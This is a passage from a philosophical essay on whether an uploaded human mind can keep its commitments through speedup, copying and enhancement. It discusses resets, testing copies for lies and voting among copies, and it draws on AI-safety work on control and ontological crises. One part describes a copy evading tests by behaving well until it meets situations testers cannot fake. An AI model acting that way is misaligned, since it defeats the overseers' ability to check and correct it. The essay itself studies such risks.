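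The institution would also test the workers. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of one person, with some copies in stressful situations or on drugs, while other people or programs monitor the copies' brains for signs of lying. Some copies might spend years in different surroundings so that the testers could see how they change.

Frequent resets make testing easier because testers only need to cover short stretches of life. But a thousand week-long tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per week. At that rate, a year of weekly copies would have a 14% chance of at least one failure. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real life. A copy who wanted to deceive her testers could behave well until she met something they couldn't easily fake, such as a very long relationship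 with someone she knows as well as she knows Joris.

### Eleven votes

If fresh copies disagree, the institution could take a vote. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority voting specifically for drift that is effectively random, with voters who have slightly different backgrounds and judge independently.

Suppose eleven copies vote on the telephone question, and each has a 10% chance of giving an answer that Hanne would have rejected on upload day if she had understood everything involved. The majority is wrong if at least six are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

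P(wrong majority) = Σ C(11,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies from eleven. The sum is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all eleven make the same mistake, perhaps because the saved state has a blind spot. The probability of a wrong majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or about 5.03%.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with a 5% chance of a shared error |
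|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 5.00% |

The shared error keeps the total risk at 5% or higher however many voters there are, much as shared drift limits how steady the average of a large group can be. Going from one voter to eleven cuts the risk from independent mistakes by a factor of more than 300, but cuts the total risk only to about a third of its original level.

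Voting also works only while most copies are usually right. If long service has given each copy a 60% chance of error, a majority vote among eleven copies is wrong 75% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. Fresh copies are therefore safer voters than experienced ones, although they have to learn about the situation first.

The institution could make the copies' errors more independent by giving them more varied experience, but experience also makes them drift. It could also include voters who aren't Hanne. Shulman suggests something similar for enforcing treaties between states run by different superorganisms. Each state contributes copies to joint inspection teams, every member can raise the alarm independently, and the team members are regularly reset to saved versions. A copy of Hanne's sister wouldn't have all of Hanne's blind spots, but she would know less about what Hanne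 meant by honesty, so it might be better to let her demand a second look than to give her an equal vote.

For decisions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the dialect recordings, Hanne could require approval from at least nine of the eleven copies instead of a simple majority. If their errors are independent, the copies would wrongly approve a deletion about once in 22 million cases, but they would also block about 9% of the deletions they should allow. Requiring all eleven to approve would block 69% of them. Neither rule would protect against a blind spot that all the copies share.

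### What the methods do for each kind of enhancement

Resets limit a fast mind's subjective age. If the operator restarts Hanne from upload day every subjective week, no copy ever becomes more than a week older, whatever the speed. In the earlier example, with a 1% yearly chance that she would give up the honesty rule for good, the rule would almost certainly not last a thousand years. With weekly resets and the same yearly risk, about ten of the 52,000 copies over those thousand years would give it up, and each would have at most a few days left to live. But the operator can't reset Joris, so if one of the ten lies to him about his health, he will still remember it after she is reset.

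Resets also give other people unlimited attempts at persuasion. Someone who wants Hanne to approve a kind lie can try one argument on Monday's copy and another on the next copy, who won't remember the first. Once an argument works, it should work again on any copy in the same circumstances. A record of earlier attempts would help if each copy read it before talking to strangers.

The marriage would be very strange, because when Joris was 70, his wife would remember nothing after the age of 54. Every week she would love him exactly as she did on upload day, and she would have to read about the last sixteen years again.

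Resetting to a saved state helps a group of copies more than a single upload, because it limits both divergence and selection among them. But a fault in the saved state then affects every copy, and comparing the copies won't reveal it. The twenty-six Hannes could finish many small tasks this way. They would still have trouble with the parts of the dictionary that need one person to keep the whole language in her head for years.

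A mind whose thinking has improved in quality is the hardest case, because the old Hanne may not be able to follow what the new one says. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than the individual testers, and giving several testers more computing power to check its decisions. Ten old Hannes with a month to study each decision might be able to check the new Hanne if she is only a little cleverer, but more time won't help if she can think in ways they could never follow.

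They could ask for a summary, but the new Hanne would probably be the best person to write it, and she could make almost anything sound reasonable without saying anything false. The essay's countermeasure is to have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would lead the old Hanne to object. The old Hanne would then hear arguments both for and against the new one. She might still reject a good change because she didn't understand the reason for it.

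Resets can't resolve this either, because restoring a state saved before the enhancement removes the enhancement, and restoring one saved afterwards keeps any change in her values that came with it.

### Is it wrong to keep deleting people?

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. It discusses them partly because unscrupulous people might use them anyway, and partly because it may be possible to design AI systems that these methods wouldn't harm. An upload of Hanne is a human mind, so the second reason doesn't apply to it.

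At 1,000 times human speed, a reset after every week the upload experiences means deleting someone about every ten minutes, or 52,000 times a year. Philosophers disagree about whether these would be deaths or cases of mild amnesia. If an institution thinks there is even a 10% chance that each deletion is a death, the expected number of deaths is 5,200 a year, all to keep one woman's values steady. That seems far too many for the sake of a dictionary, even if Hanne volunteered.

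Her consent is also less secure than it looks. Every copy remembers agreeing, because Hanne agreed before her state was saved, but a copy may feel differently on Sunday night, when she is about to be deleted. We normally let people withdraw consent to dangerous treatment up to the last moment. Under this scheme, a wish to live would look like drift, and the operator would have a reason to delete her sooner or to look for a saved state whose copies don't develop such wishes.

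Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a gentler arrangement in which temporary copies finish their work and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. If one copy of Hanne retires each week and runs at a thousandth of human speed, then after twenty years the 1,043 retired copies together need about as much processing as one Hanne at ordinary speed. They need more than a thousand times as much memory, because slowing a mind doesn't make it smaller. Retirement removes the copies' fear of death but doesn't end their separation from Joris. If he lives another 25 years, a retired Hanne experiences about nine days before he dies.

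The retired copies can keep changing without harming the commitments, as long as they have no say over the work. They may object to being left out.

Testing raises a problem for someone with Hanne's honesty rule, which forbids deceiving people for their own good. A staged situation works only if the person in it thinks it might be real, so copies of Hanne who ran the tests would have to break the rule. She could agree on upload day that anyone may test her without notice, and then no copy would have grounds to assume that what she sees is real. It's less clear that this agreement would make it honest to show a copy a staged scene of Joris dying, for example.

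Someone who accepted all of this might still object that resets stop a person from growing up. A reset removes the changes a person endorses along with the drift. If Hanne realizes after three months of thought that she has been unfair to her sister, the next copy goes back to being unfair. If Joris dies, the operator can keep the news from each new copy, which breaks the honesty rule on her behalf, or can tell her. If the operator tells her, a new Hanne goes through the first week of grief every week, and none gets past it.

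The operator could let Hanne grow by updating the saved state. Karnofsky suggests that digital people could make copies to study philosophical questions in depth and report back to the original. Once a year, fresh copies of Hanne could hear what a longer-lived copy had learned, question her, and decide whether her state should replace the saved one. If these judges always start from the upload-day state, they will have more to catch up on every year and eventually won't understand the candidate well enough to judge her. If they start from last year's state, they will understand her well, but a series of small changes, each acceptable to the Hanne of the year before, could end with a woman whom the first Hanne would have refused.

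Whoever controls the saved states also has great power over the people in them. Karnofsky describes software that resets an entire virtual community, residents included, if a different religion becomes dominant or a different person takes power. He finds this disturbing but notes that the same mechanism could permanently protect human rights. Shulman likewise thinks that police and officials who are always fresh copies of one trusted mind could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Hanne would have to trust the operator's values to stay steady too, and an operator who is never reset has as much time to drift as she would have had without resets.

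## What does altering a mind to make it smarter do to its values?

In the cases so far, Hanne changed only through her own mind's response to her experiences. Forty years among people who despise dictionaries change her because her brain, still built as it was on upload day, responds to their company. Quality enhancement changes the brain itself. If her values depend on the same mechanisms as her beliefs and habits, an engineer who improves her memory may also unknowingly change how much she values her marriage.

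A smarter Hanne might also give up a commitment because she has understood something that the original couldn't, rather than because the edit changed her values directly. The engineer can roughly tell these apart by editing a copy and asking her about Joris in the first minute, before she has had time to think or learn anything. If her answer has already changed, the edit changed it. If she changes her mind after a month of thought, the cause is harder to identify.

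### Four methods

The simplest way to make a mind smarter is to add capacity. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra processors might not make a mind faster but could give it something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. He supports this with correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. The human correlation is modest, about 0.24 in a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence between people.

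Another method is to imitate drugs or surgery in software. A drug that strengthens one kind of chemical signal acts wherever the blood carries it, but an engineer could strengthen the same signal in one region of an emulation, by an exact amount, and undo the change afterwards. Sotala mentions editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. But boredom is partly how Hanne notices that something isn't worth doing, so without it she might happily spend ten years on the spelling variants of a single word.

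Engineers who don't know how brains produce intelligence can still search for improvements by trial and error. They make many copies of Hanne, alter each one slightly at random, test them all, keep the cleverest and repeat the process from that copy. This is evolution toward a goal the engineers have chosen.

The last method, redesign, does need one. Sotala describes the mind as a set of specialised modules and suggests that a mind able to design new ones could eventually outperform biological minds in any domain. Researchers have proposed human modules for language and number, but also for jealousy, recognising kin and detecting cheats. A better cheat detector would help Hanne with the informant who invents words, but it might also make her suspicious of Joris. Adding a new module for the dialect's grammar alongside the old ones seems less likely to interfere, though the rest of her brain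 would have to learn to use it.

Uploading could well arrive before anyone can redesign a brain. To emulate Hanne, technicians need a good scan, an accurate model of individual neurons and a large enough computer, but they don't need to know how her neurons together produce her skill as a lexicographer. Someone who copied a working car in every detail would learn something about how cars work, as sceptics point out, but would still know much more about its parts than about how to design a faster one. The first methods for making an uploaded person smarter would therefore probably be the ones that require the least understanding.

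### Searching for a cleverer Hanne

Some futurists have worried in particular about searching for enhancements by trial and error. The search would keep alterations that raise intelligence, but we understand brains too poorly to predict which of them would also change values. These side effects would accumulate with each round.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose each round makes 1,000 altered copies and keeps the one who does best on intelligence tests. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the alterations also shift each copy's attachment to honesty, with a standard deviation of one unit.

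If the shifts are unrelated to intelligence, each winner's honesty moves at random. These moves partly cancel, as in the random walk described earlier, and after 25 rounds the total is typically about 5 units. But if the shifts have even a weak correlation of 0.2 with intelligence, the winner's honesty moves by an average of 0.65 units per round (0.2 × 3.24), always in the same direction. After 25 rounds that comes to about 16 units, roughly three times the typical random total, even though a correlation that weak would be hard to notice in one round.

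The operator could also test for honesty. If he first discards every copy whose honesty changed by more than a tenth of a unit, about 80 of the 1,000 remain. The best of 80 is typically 2.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000, so he gives up only a quarter of the gain in each round, which seems worthwhile.

The operator needs more copies when there are more commitments to protect. If Hanne's three commitments shift independently, only about one copy in 2,000 passes all three tests, so a round of 1,000 will more often than not produce none. To have 80 to choose from, he needs about 160,000 copies per round. He also needs tests that can detect a shift of a tenth of a unit. Even then, the tests don't protect a commitment that nobody thought to test.

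In the more hopeful version of the argument, the search doesn't have to go on for long, because Hanne might eventually become clever enough to see how to improve herself without disturbing her values any further. Whether that happens in time depends on how far those values have changed by then and whether she still wants the original ones back.

### Who would run the search?

With 160,000 copies per round, 25 rounds would use four million copies of Hanne. Most alterations to a working brain make it worse, so a large share of the copies would be confused, frightened or mad, and each would have been Hanne until the alteration. Shulman expects such experiments to leave most of the altered emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He considers it essential that the experimenter can delete the failures and reuse their hardware, because otherwise nobody could afford the experiments.

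A person who would do this to her own copies is unusual, and Hanne would probably refuse. The first uploads may already be unusually tolerant of risk, because the early procedures will probably destroy the brain and may often fail. Those who go on to search over altered copies will also be people who aren't horrified by four million damaged copies. Both kinds of selection seem to exclude people who would stop a profitable search because the latest winning copy had been a little cold to her husband.

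A single organisation that controlled uploading could get better volunteers by choosing cautious people and refusing the rest. It could also upload people whose brains are already in frozen storage, who have much less to lose from a risky procedure. Many of today's uploading enthusiasts also worry about the safety of advanced AI, so the first volunteers might be more careful than their appetite for risk suggests. This last effect is probably smaller, and it could vanish once uploading becomes ordinary.

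Shulman argues that competition could force the widespread adoption of an alteration that raises productivity, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or changed values. A version of Hanne who declined would lose her work to one who accepted, and with wages near subsistence she might then be unable to pay for her own hardware. Shulman also expects some alterations to work only on the person they were developed on, and others to work on unrelated emulations too. An alteration that is safe for another lexicographer might therefore be dangerous for Hanne.

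Hanson doubts that such searches would achieve much. In *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations to resemble ordinary people for a long time, because random changes mostly damage brains and nobody will know enough to pick useful ones. If he is right, the searches would endanger Hanne's values less but also add less to Hanne's intelligence.

### Why brains are hard to upgrade

A biological argument supports Hanson's doubt. Evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are. Enlarging one part therefore puts the others in surroundings they were never adapted to, even if the enlarged part works perfectly.

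Williams syndrome shows how a change in the balance between parts of the brain can affect what a person cares about. People with the syndrome lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. They have trouble with arithmetic and shapes, but many talk fluently, and they are extraordinarily friendly. As children, they often approach strangers without fear. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that the rear of their cortex is reduced while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have more influence than usual. On that account, shrinking some parts of the brain, without adding anything, has changed how much the person cares about company.

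The explanation is open to dispute. A child who is bad at puzzles and good at conversation will practise conversation, and practice alone might account for the fluency. Practice is a less convincing explanation of why a child doesn't fear strangers.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have proposed testing enhancements by asking why, if a simple change would make people cleverer without any drawback, evolution hasn't already made it. For example, some memory drugs raise levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. The brain could easily produce more acetylcholine itself, so perhaps having more has a disadvantage that we haven't noticed.

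In some cases, evolution didn't make people smarter because of limits that don't apply to uploads. A larger brain needs more food, which was scarce for most of human history, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Software has neither problem, so extra neurons are among the more promising upgrades. But knowing why evolution didn't make a change doesn't show whether the change would preserve a person's values. Evolution favored traits that left more descendants, so a change that made people cleverer and less loyal to their spouses might have spread or died out for reasons unrelated to the values Hanne wants to keep.

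### Starting with somebody good

Bostrom has discussed enhancement as a way to make a very intelligent mind with decent motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that he divides the ways of making such a mind safe into limiting what it can do and selecting what it wants. One way of selecting what it wants is augmentation, which *Superintelligence 14* summarizes as starting with a creature whose motives are already desirable and making it smarter, instead of designing good motives from scratch. A brain emulation is the obvious candidate, since it should start with human desires.

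This approach is attractive because nobody has to write those desires down. Hanne could not define honesty precisely enough for a programmer, but she has been practising it for decades. However, nobody can read her desires off her brain, so nobody can find the honesty rule there and check that an upgrade has left it alone. A reader in the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 14* argues that an engineered mind with years of testing behind it might be a safer starting point than an emulation, because its designers could trace where its values are.

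Bostrom also considers deliberately adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. He leaves open whether anyone could do this precisely enough to keep the emulation safe as it became far more intelligent.

Hanne's three commitments mostly don't matter for Bostrom's purpose. If a far smarter Hanne were kind to everyone but no longer loved Joris in particular, augmentation would have succeeded by Bostrom's standard, even though she would have lost her marriage. Her own standard is much stricter, so reassurance about augmentation based on his doesn't necessarily apply to her.

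People who discuss augmentation disagree about whether a small change in values is a small problem. Pessimists point out that an upgrade might remove somebody's compassion but leave her love of power intact, which would be worse than a mind with no human motives. Optimists distinguish between removing a value and changing its weight. Suppose an edit makes Hanne care slightly less about Joris relative to the dictionary. If she is also much more capable, she may finish the dictionary quickly and have all the time she wants for him, so the change matters less than it would have before. If the edit removes her love for him, greater ability doesn't help, because she has no reason to use it on his behalf.

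The distinction is useful, but it works better for projects than for loyalties, because Hanne can't complete a marriage the way she can complete a dictionary. Joris might mind being second even if she never missed a call.

### What altering real brains has done

Doctors already alter the brains of living people, and researchers have sometimes measured the effects on their personalities or moral judgements. The studies vary widely in quality.

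In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons place electrodes in a small brain structure that helps control movement. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutchman whose stimulator freed him from severe disability but made him manic. No setting restored his movement without causing mania. His doctors switched the device off, judged him competent to decide while it was off, and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His case comes close to letting the earlier self decide, because switching off the stimulator brought that self back.

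Michael Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients in Paris for 18 to 24 months after the same operation. The patients' movement improved greatly and their mental abilities stayed about the same, yet many had new difficulties with their spouses, their work and their sense of who they were. The electrodes may not have caused these difficulties directly, since a marriage that has adapted to one partner's illness can go wrong when that partner recovers. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and concluded that claims about stimulation changing patients' personality or identity rested on very little first-hand evidence.

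Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) gave some of 175 healthy adults a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Participants could give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. Those on placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger, while those on citalopram gave up about 60p and 73p. The drug raised the value people placed on avoiding pain by about 70%, without any argument or experience to persuade them.

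Longer treatment can also shift personality. In a trial with 240 depressed patients, Tony Tang and colleagues (2009) compared people on the antidepressant paroxetine with people on placebo whose depression had improved equally. Neuroticism fell 6.8 times as much on the drug, and extraversion rose 3.5 times as much. Many of the patients presumably welcomed this change, so their earlier selves might have endorsed it.

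Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths (2011) gave psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. In the 30 who reported a full mystical experience, openness rose and was still above its starting level more than a year later. This became a well-known example of a single experience changing an adult's personality, but later evidence has only partly supported it. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial in which 59 depressed patients received either psilocybin or a standard antidepressant. Openness had risen slightly in both groups after six weeks, but the rise was no longer significant at six months, and the two treatments didn't differ significantly.

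Oxytocin, a hormone reputed to make people trusting, is a clearer case of a finding that failed to replicate. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had volunteers decide how much money to entrust to a stranger. Of the 29 who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 677 people and found no overall effect. A study with 29 people in each group can easily produce a striking result by chance, and several of the other studies here are no larger.

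Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that contributes to emotion. They were much more willing than other people to approve of harming one person with their own hands to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a hiding place. They judged less agonising questions much as other people did. Their general intelligence was normal, so a change to the brain can alter moral judgement without affecting general intelligence.

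Diseases can do the same over several years. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character affected their answers far more than memory loss did. Of the diseases, frontotemporal dementia, which can make a considerate person callous while her memory is still good, affected their answers most.

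All of this supports the worry that altering a brain can alter what its owner cares about, sometimes within hours. It is much weaker evidence about enhancement, because hardly any of these interventions made anyone smarter. Stimulation for Parkinson's usually makes it harder to think of words. In a meta-analysis of 612 patients by Thomas Parsons and colleagues, performance at listing words from a category fell by about 0.7 standard deviations.

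Attempts to raise intelligence directly have mostly disappointed. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on working-memory training and found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, with no convincing gain in general reasoning. School does raise IQ scores, by roughly one to five points per year according to Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. But pupils also meet new friends and ideas there, so we can't tell how much of any change in their values comes from being more intelligent. Nobody has made a group of adults substantially more intelligent and then checked whether they still cared about the same people and things.

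### A hundred edits

One edit that works would probably lead to more. If each edit independently has a 99% chance of leaving the honesty rule intact, the rule survives *n* edits with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 90% after ten edits but only 37% after a hundred. If Hanne's three commitments each run this risk independently, the chance that all three survive a hundred edits is about 5%. The risk per edit would have to be about one in a thousand for a single commitment to have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred edits.

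These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which could fail in several ways. The table compares four versions.

| Assumption about the edits | Commitment intact after 10 | Intact after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% risk | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| As above, but tests catch 90% of harmful edits, which the engineer reverses | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| A 90% chance that the method never harms the commitment; otherwise each edit has a 10% risk | 0.93 | 0.90 |
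| The risk is 0.1% for the first edit, 0.2% for the second, and so on | 0.95 | 0.005 |

The second row describes a careful mind. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference page on the subject, lists the use of backups during self-modification as a possible advantage for an emulation, and Sotala describes two ways to decide when a backup is necessary. A mind could try to prove mathematically that an edit leaves its goals unchanged, or it could edit copies of itself and test them intensively over a long period. A proof requires an exact statement of the goal, and nobody knows how to state "Hanne loves Joris" as a property of about 86 billion simulated neurons, so the mind would have to rely on testing.

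Some harmful edits would also damage the wish to find them. In Sotala's example, an upload distressed about friends dying relieves her distress by making herself believe they are still alive. Once she believes it, she has no reason to repair herself. If one in twenty harmful edits has an effect like this, Hanne can catch at most 95% of harmful edits by examining herself, however thorough she is, and the commitment has at most about a 95% chance of surviving a hundred edits. An unedited copy could examine her instead, as long as the copy can still follow what she says.

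Another weakness is that a change in someone's emotional balance may take months to show in her behaviour. If an engineer discovers at edit 80 that edit 30 began to erode Hanne's marriage, he may have to undo the fifty later improvements as well, since each was designed for a brain that included edit 30. By then Hanne is enjoying all fifty and may not want to lose them.

In the third row, the first edit also carries an average risk of 1%, but the commitment is far more likely to survive a hundred edits than in the first row. The risks are not independent here, because they all depend on whether the method is sound, so early results help predict later ones. After ten edits without harm, the chance that the method is sound rises from 90% to about 96%.

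In the fourth row, the commitment is more likely to survive ten edits than it would be at a steady 1% risk, but it is almost certainly gone after a hundred. This matches the biological argument that a brain can tolerate some changes but each one uses up some of its tolerance. An engineer who had seen ten successes would have trouble telling whether the third row or the fourth applied, and the right decision about the next ninety edits would be opposite in the two cases.

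### Could values survive anyway?

One reason for optimism is that brains can tolerate a lot of damage. Some people who had a cerebral hemisphere removed as children grew up to hold jobs and live independently. Most strokes don't change what people are loyal to. If a commitment consists of many beliefs, habits and feelings in different parts of the brain, a local edit would disturb only a few of them, and the rest should sustain the commitment. But hemisphere removal is usually done in childhood, when the brain reorganises most easily, and Hanne's brain is 54 years old. An engineer could perhaps make an emulated brain more adaptable, but that would be another edit.

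This kind of redundancy has two limits. First, it protects best against local changes. Citalopram affected each volunteer's concern for others without targeting the place where it was stored, because the drug acted on a signal used all over the brain. An edit that adjusts a signal everywhere can weaken all the supports of a commitment at once.

The other limit is that redundancy can hide damage. Suppose Hanne's love for Joris has a hundred supports and lasts while at least sixty of them work, and each edit disables a tenth of those remaining. After four edits about 66 are left, and she passes every test of her affection. After the fifth, about 59 are left, and she fails. The earlier tests didn't detect the damage because they measured only whether she loved him, not how many supports were left. But living brains rebuild connections. If Hanne spent enough time with Joris between edits to replace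 the lost supports, she might never fall below sixty.

There is also some statistical evidence that people's characters don't differ much with their intelligence. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined studies of more than 160,000 people and found that intelligence correlated at 0.20 with openness and −0.09 with neuroticism, and hardly at all with extraversion, conscientiousness or agreeableness.

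This is encouraging, particularly for the search described above, where even a weak correlation did most of the harm. But we can't tell from correlations among people born different what happens when somebody changes a finished brain. Tall people are no clumsier than short people, yet a teenager who grows ten centimetres in a year may trip over things until he adjusts. The figures also cover only the human range of intelligence, and quality enhancement is meant to go beyond it.

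Extra working memory is probably the upgrade least likely to change someone's values. It doesn't require adjusting the chemistry of emotion, and Hanne would use it to hold more of the things she already thinks about. It could still change her conduct. Lying is hard work for her now because she has to remember what she told to whom and keep the stories consistent. With ten times the working memory, that would be easy. If some of her honesty came from disliking the effort rather than from thinking deception is wrong, the upgrade will remove that part without changing her values, and she may lie the next time Joris asks whether she is bored.

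## If greater understanding overturns a commitment, is that a loss?

Suppose the engineers avoid side effects. After every edit, Hanne still loves Joris, keeps the honesty rule and works on the dictionary. Then she spends a year thinking with her new abilities and no longer objects to deceiving people for their own good. She has reasons, but the Hanne of upload day, restarted from her saved state, can't follow even the best summary of them anyone can write.

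The test for drift is whether the earlier self would accept a change after learning the reasons for it. It works only when she can learn them. When she can't, philosophers disagree about whose judgement should count.

Sometimes overturning a commitment is clearly not a loss. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. He would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Few people would call that a corruption of his values, because there was never any happiness to protect. Similarly, Hanne can cut an informant's invented words from the dictionary without giving up anything she cared about. The answer is less clear when new knowledge removes the concepts she used to make a commitment, or when the facts stay the same and she changes her mind about what matters.

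### A promise to "my spouse" when there are several of each

A goal may be stated in terms that a better model of the world no longer contains. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is a model of what exists and how it behaves. His example is a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving it unable to use the goal to decide what to do. He wrote about artificial agents, but he notes that people face such crises too.

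De Blanc proposes translating the goal. Suppose *U* is a rule that scores every state in the old model, and φ is a map from states in the new model to states in the old one. The agent can then score a new state by applying *U* to the corresponding old state. The map may be uncertain, assigning a new state 50% to one old state and 50% to another. To choose the map, de Blanc also builds one in the other direction and adjusts both until each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

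De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best translation his program found matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. He admits that one could, at a stretch, interpret the goal differently and have the agent stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected.

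Hanne's marriage is harder to translate. Suppose Joris changes his mind and uploads, and two copies of him start from the same saved state. There are already twenty-six Hannes, and each remembers promising to be loyal to "my spouse". When she made the promise, "my" referred to one woman and "my spouse" to one man.

| Reading of the promise | Couples | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One Hanne and one Joris stay married | 1 | Twenty-five Hannes and one Joris lose the person they remember marrying |
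| Each Joris stays married to one Hanne | 2 | Twenty-four Hannes lose him, and there are 650 ways to choose the couples |
| Every Hanne is married to every Joris | 52 | Each Joris has twenty-six wives, and nobody has an exclusive marriage |
| The promise lapses | 0 | Everyone loses the marriage, though nobody wanted to end it |

The choice is harder under one of de Blanc's requirements, that the translation depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels the states. On their first day, the two Jorises differ only in their labels, so a rule that meets this requirement can't favour either of them. It has to use the third or fourth reading, or assign the couples by lottery. After a year, a difference between the Jorises could break the tie, perhaps because one of them had talked every Sunday to the Hanne working on the letter K, but the marriage would then depend on who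 happened to answer the telephone.

An agent can avoid the problem by stating its goals in terms of its own experiences, which stay the same kind of thing whatever it learns about the world. Hanne could define her spouse as whoever she hears when she phones at seven. De Blanc rejects this approach for artificial agents because their makers care about the world, and an agent's inputs are only a proxy that it might manipulate. The approach wouldn't suit Hanne either, because a recording of Joris would meet her definition.

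De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even a perfect version would need Hanne to say what the promise was for. If she wanted Joris never to be alone, the third reading preserves most of that, but the second does better if she wanted the two of them to put each other first. Hanne on upload day and a cleverer Hanne might well choose differently, and then they need to know which of them should decide.

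### Letting the earlier self decide

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask her to revoke it, and she may feel that agreeing would betray the man she married.

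Hanne could do much the same. On upload day, she could ask Joris to promise never to accept recorded replies, even if a later, smarter Hanne explains why he should.

We normally think the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes begs for one. But a cleverer Hanne has better judgement than she had on upload day, so she isn't like the smoker. Joris can refuse to be released only if he thinks, as the Russian's wife does, that the woman asking is in some sense not the woman he promised.

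But this device works equally well for bad ideals. A young landowner who believes in serfdom might fear that age will make him soft, and make his wife promise never to let him free anyone. By the same reasoning, she would betray the man she married if she let him become kinder. Most people who sympathise with the young socialist's wife do so partly because they think he was right.

Parfit also gives an argument that doesn't depend on which ideals are right. When our reasons rest on values, he says, we have to give priority to the values we now accept. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. If the young man believes these future values are worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. So the Hanne of upload day may reasonably try to protect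 the honesty rule from her successors. But a successor who has rejected the rule may, for the same reason, try to get out of the arrangement. The argument gives each of them reason to act on her own values, but it doesn't settle which of them should win.

The case is different if the earlier Hanne believes her successor will be wiser. Parfit points out that someone who expects a particular change of mind to be an improvement has in effect already changed her mind. Suppose a cleverer copy reports that the honesty rule is a mistake. If the original trusts the report, she should doubt the rule now, even though she can't follow the argument, much as a patient can accept a diagnosis she doesn't understand. But judgment can also get worse, as with the poets Parfit mentions who choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. If the original suspects that the copy has been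 corrupted, she should trust her older values.

He also considers that it may be arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. But anyone who worries about this should give weight to the views of everyone who is equally likely to be right. If the cleverer Hanne deserves a hearing because she is clever, so does an equally clever stranger who defends the honesty rule.

Another of Parfit's examples helps to separate new understanding from mere loss of interest. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost that wish, though he thought poetry as worthwhile as ever. We can therefore ask the cleverer Hanne whether somebody ought to finish the dictionary. If she agrees that somebody should but no longer wants to do it herself, she has lost interest without discovering anything wrong with the dictionary.

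### Letting the better-informed self decide

Ideal-adviser theories, by contrast, hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew much more and reasoned better. Peter Railton's well-known 1986 version is based on what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. On this version, a vastly cleverer Hanne might find dictionaries dull and still advise the ordinary Hanne to go on with hers, as a mathematician might encourage a child who loves counting. The cleverer Hanne's loss of interest wouldn't show that the original had been wrong to care.

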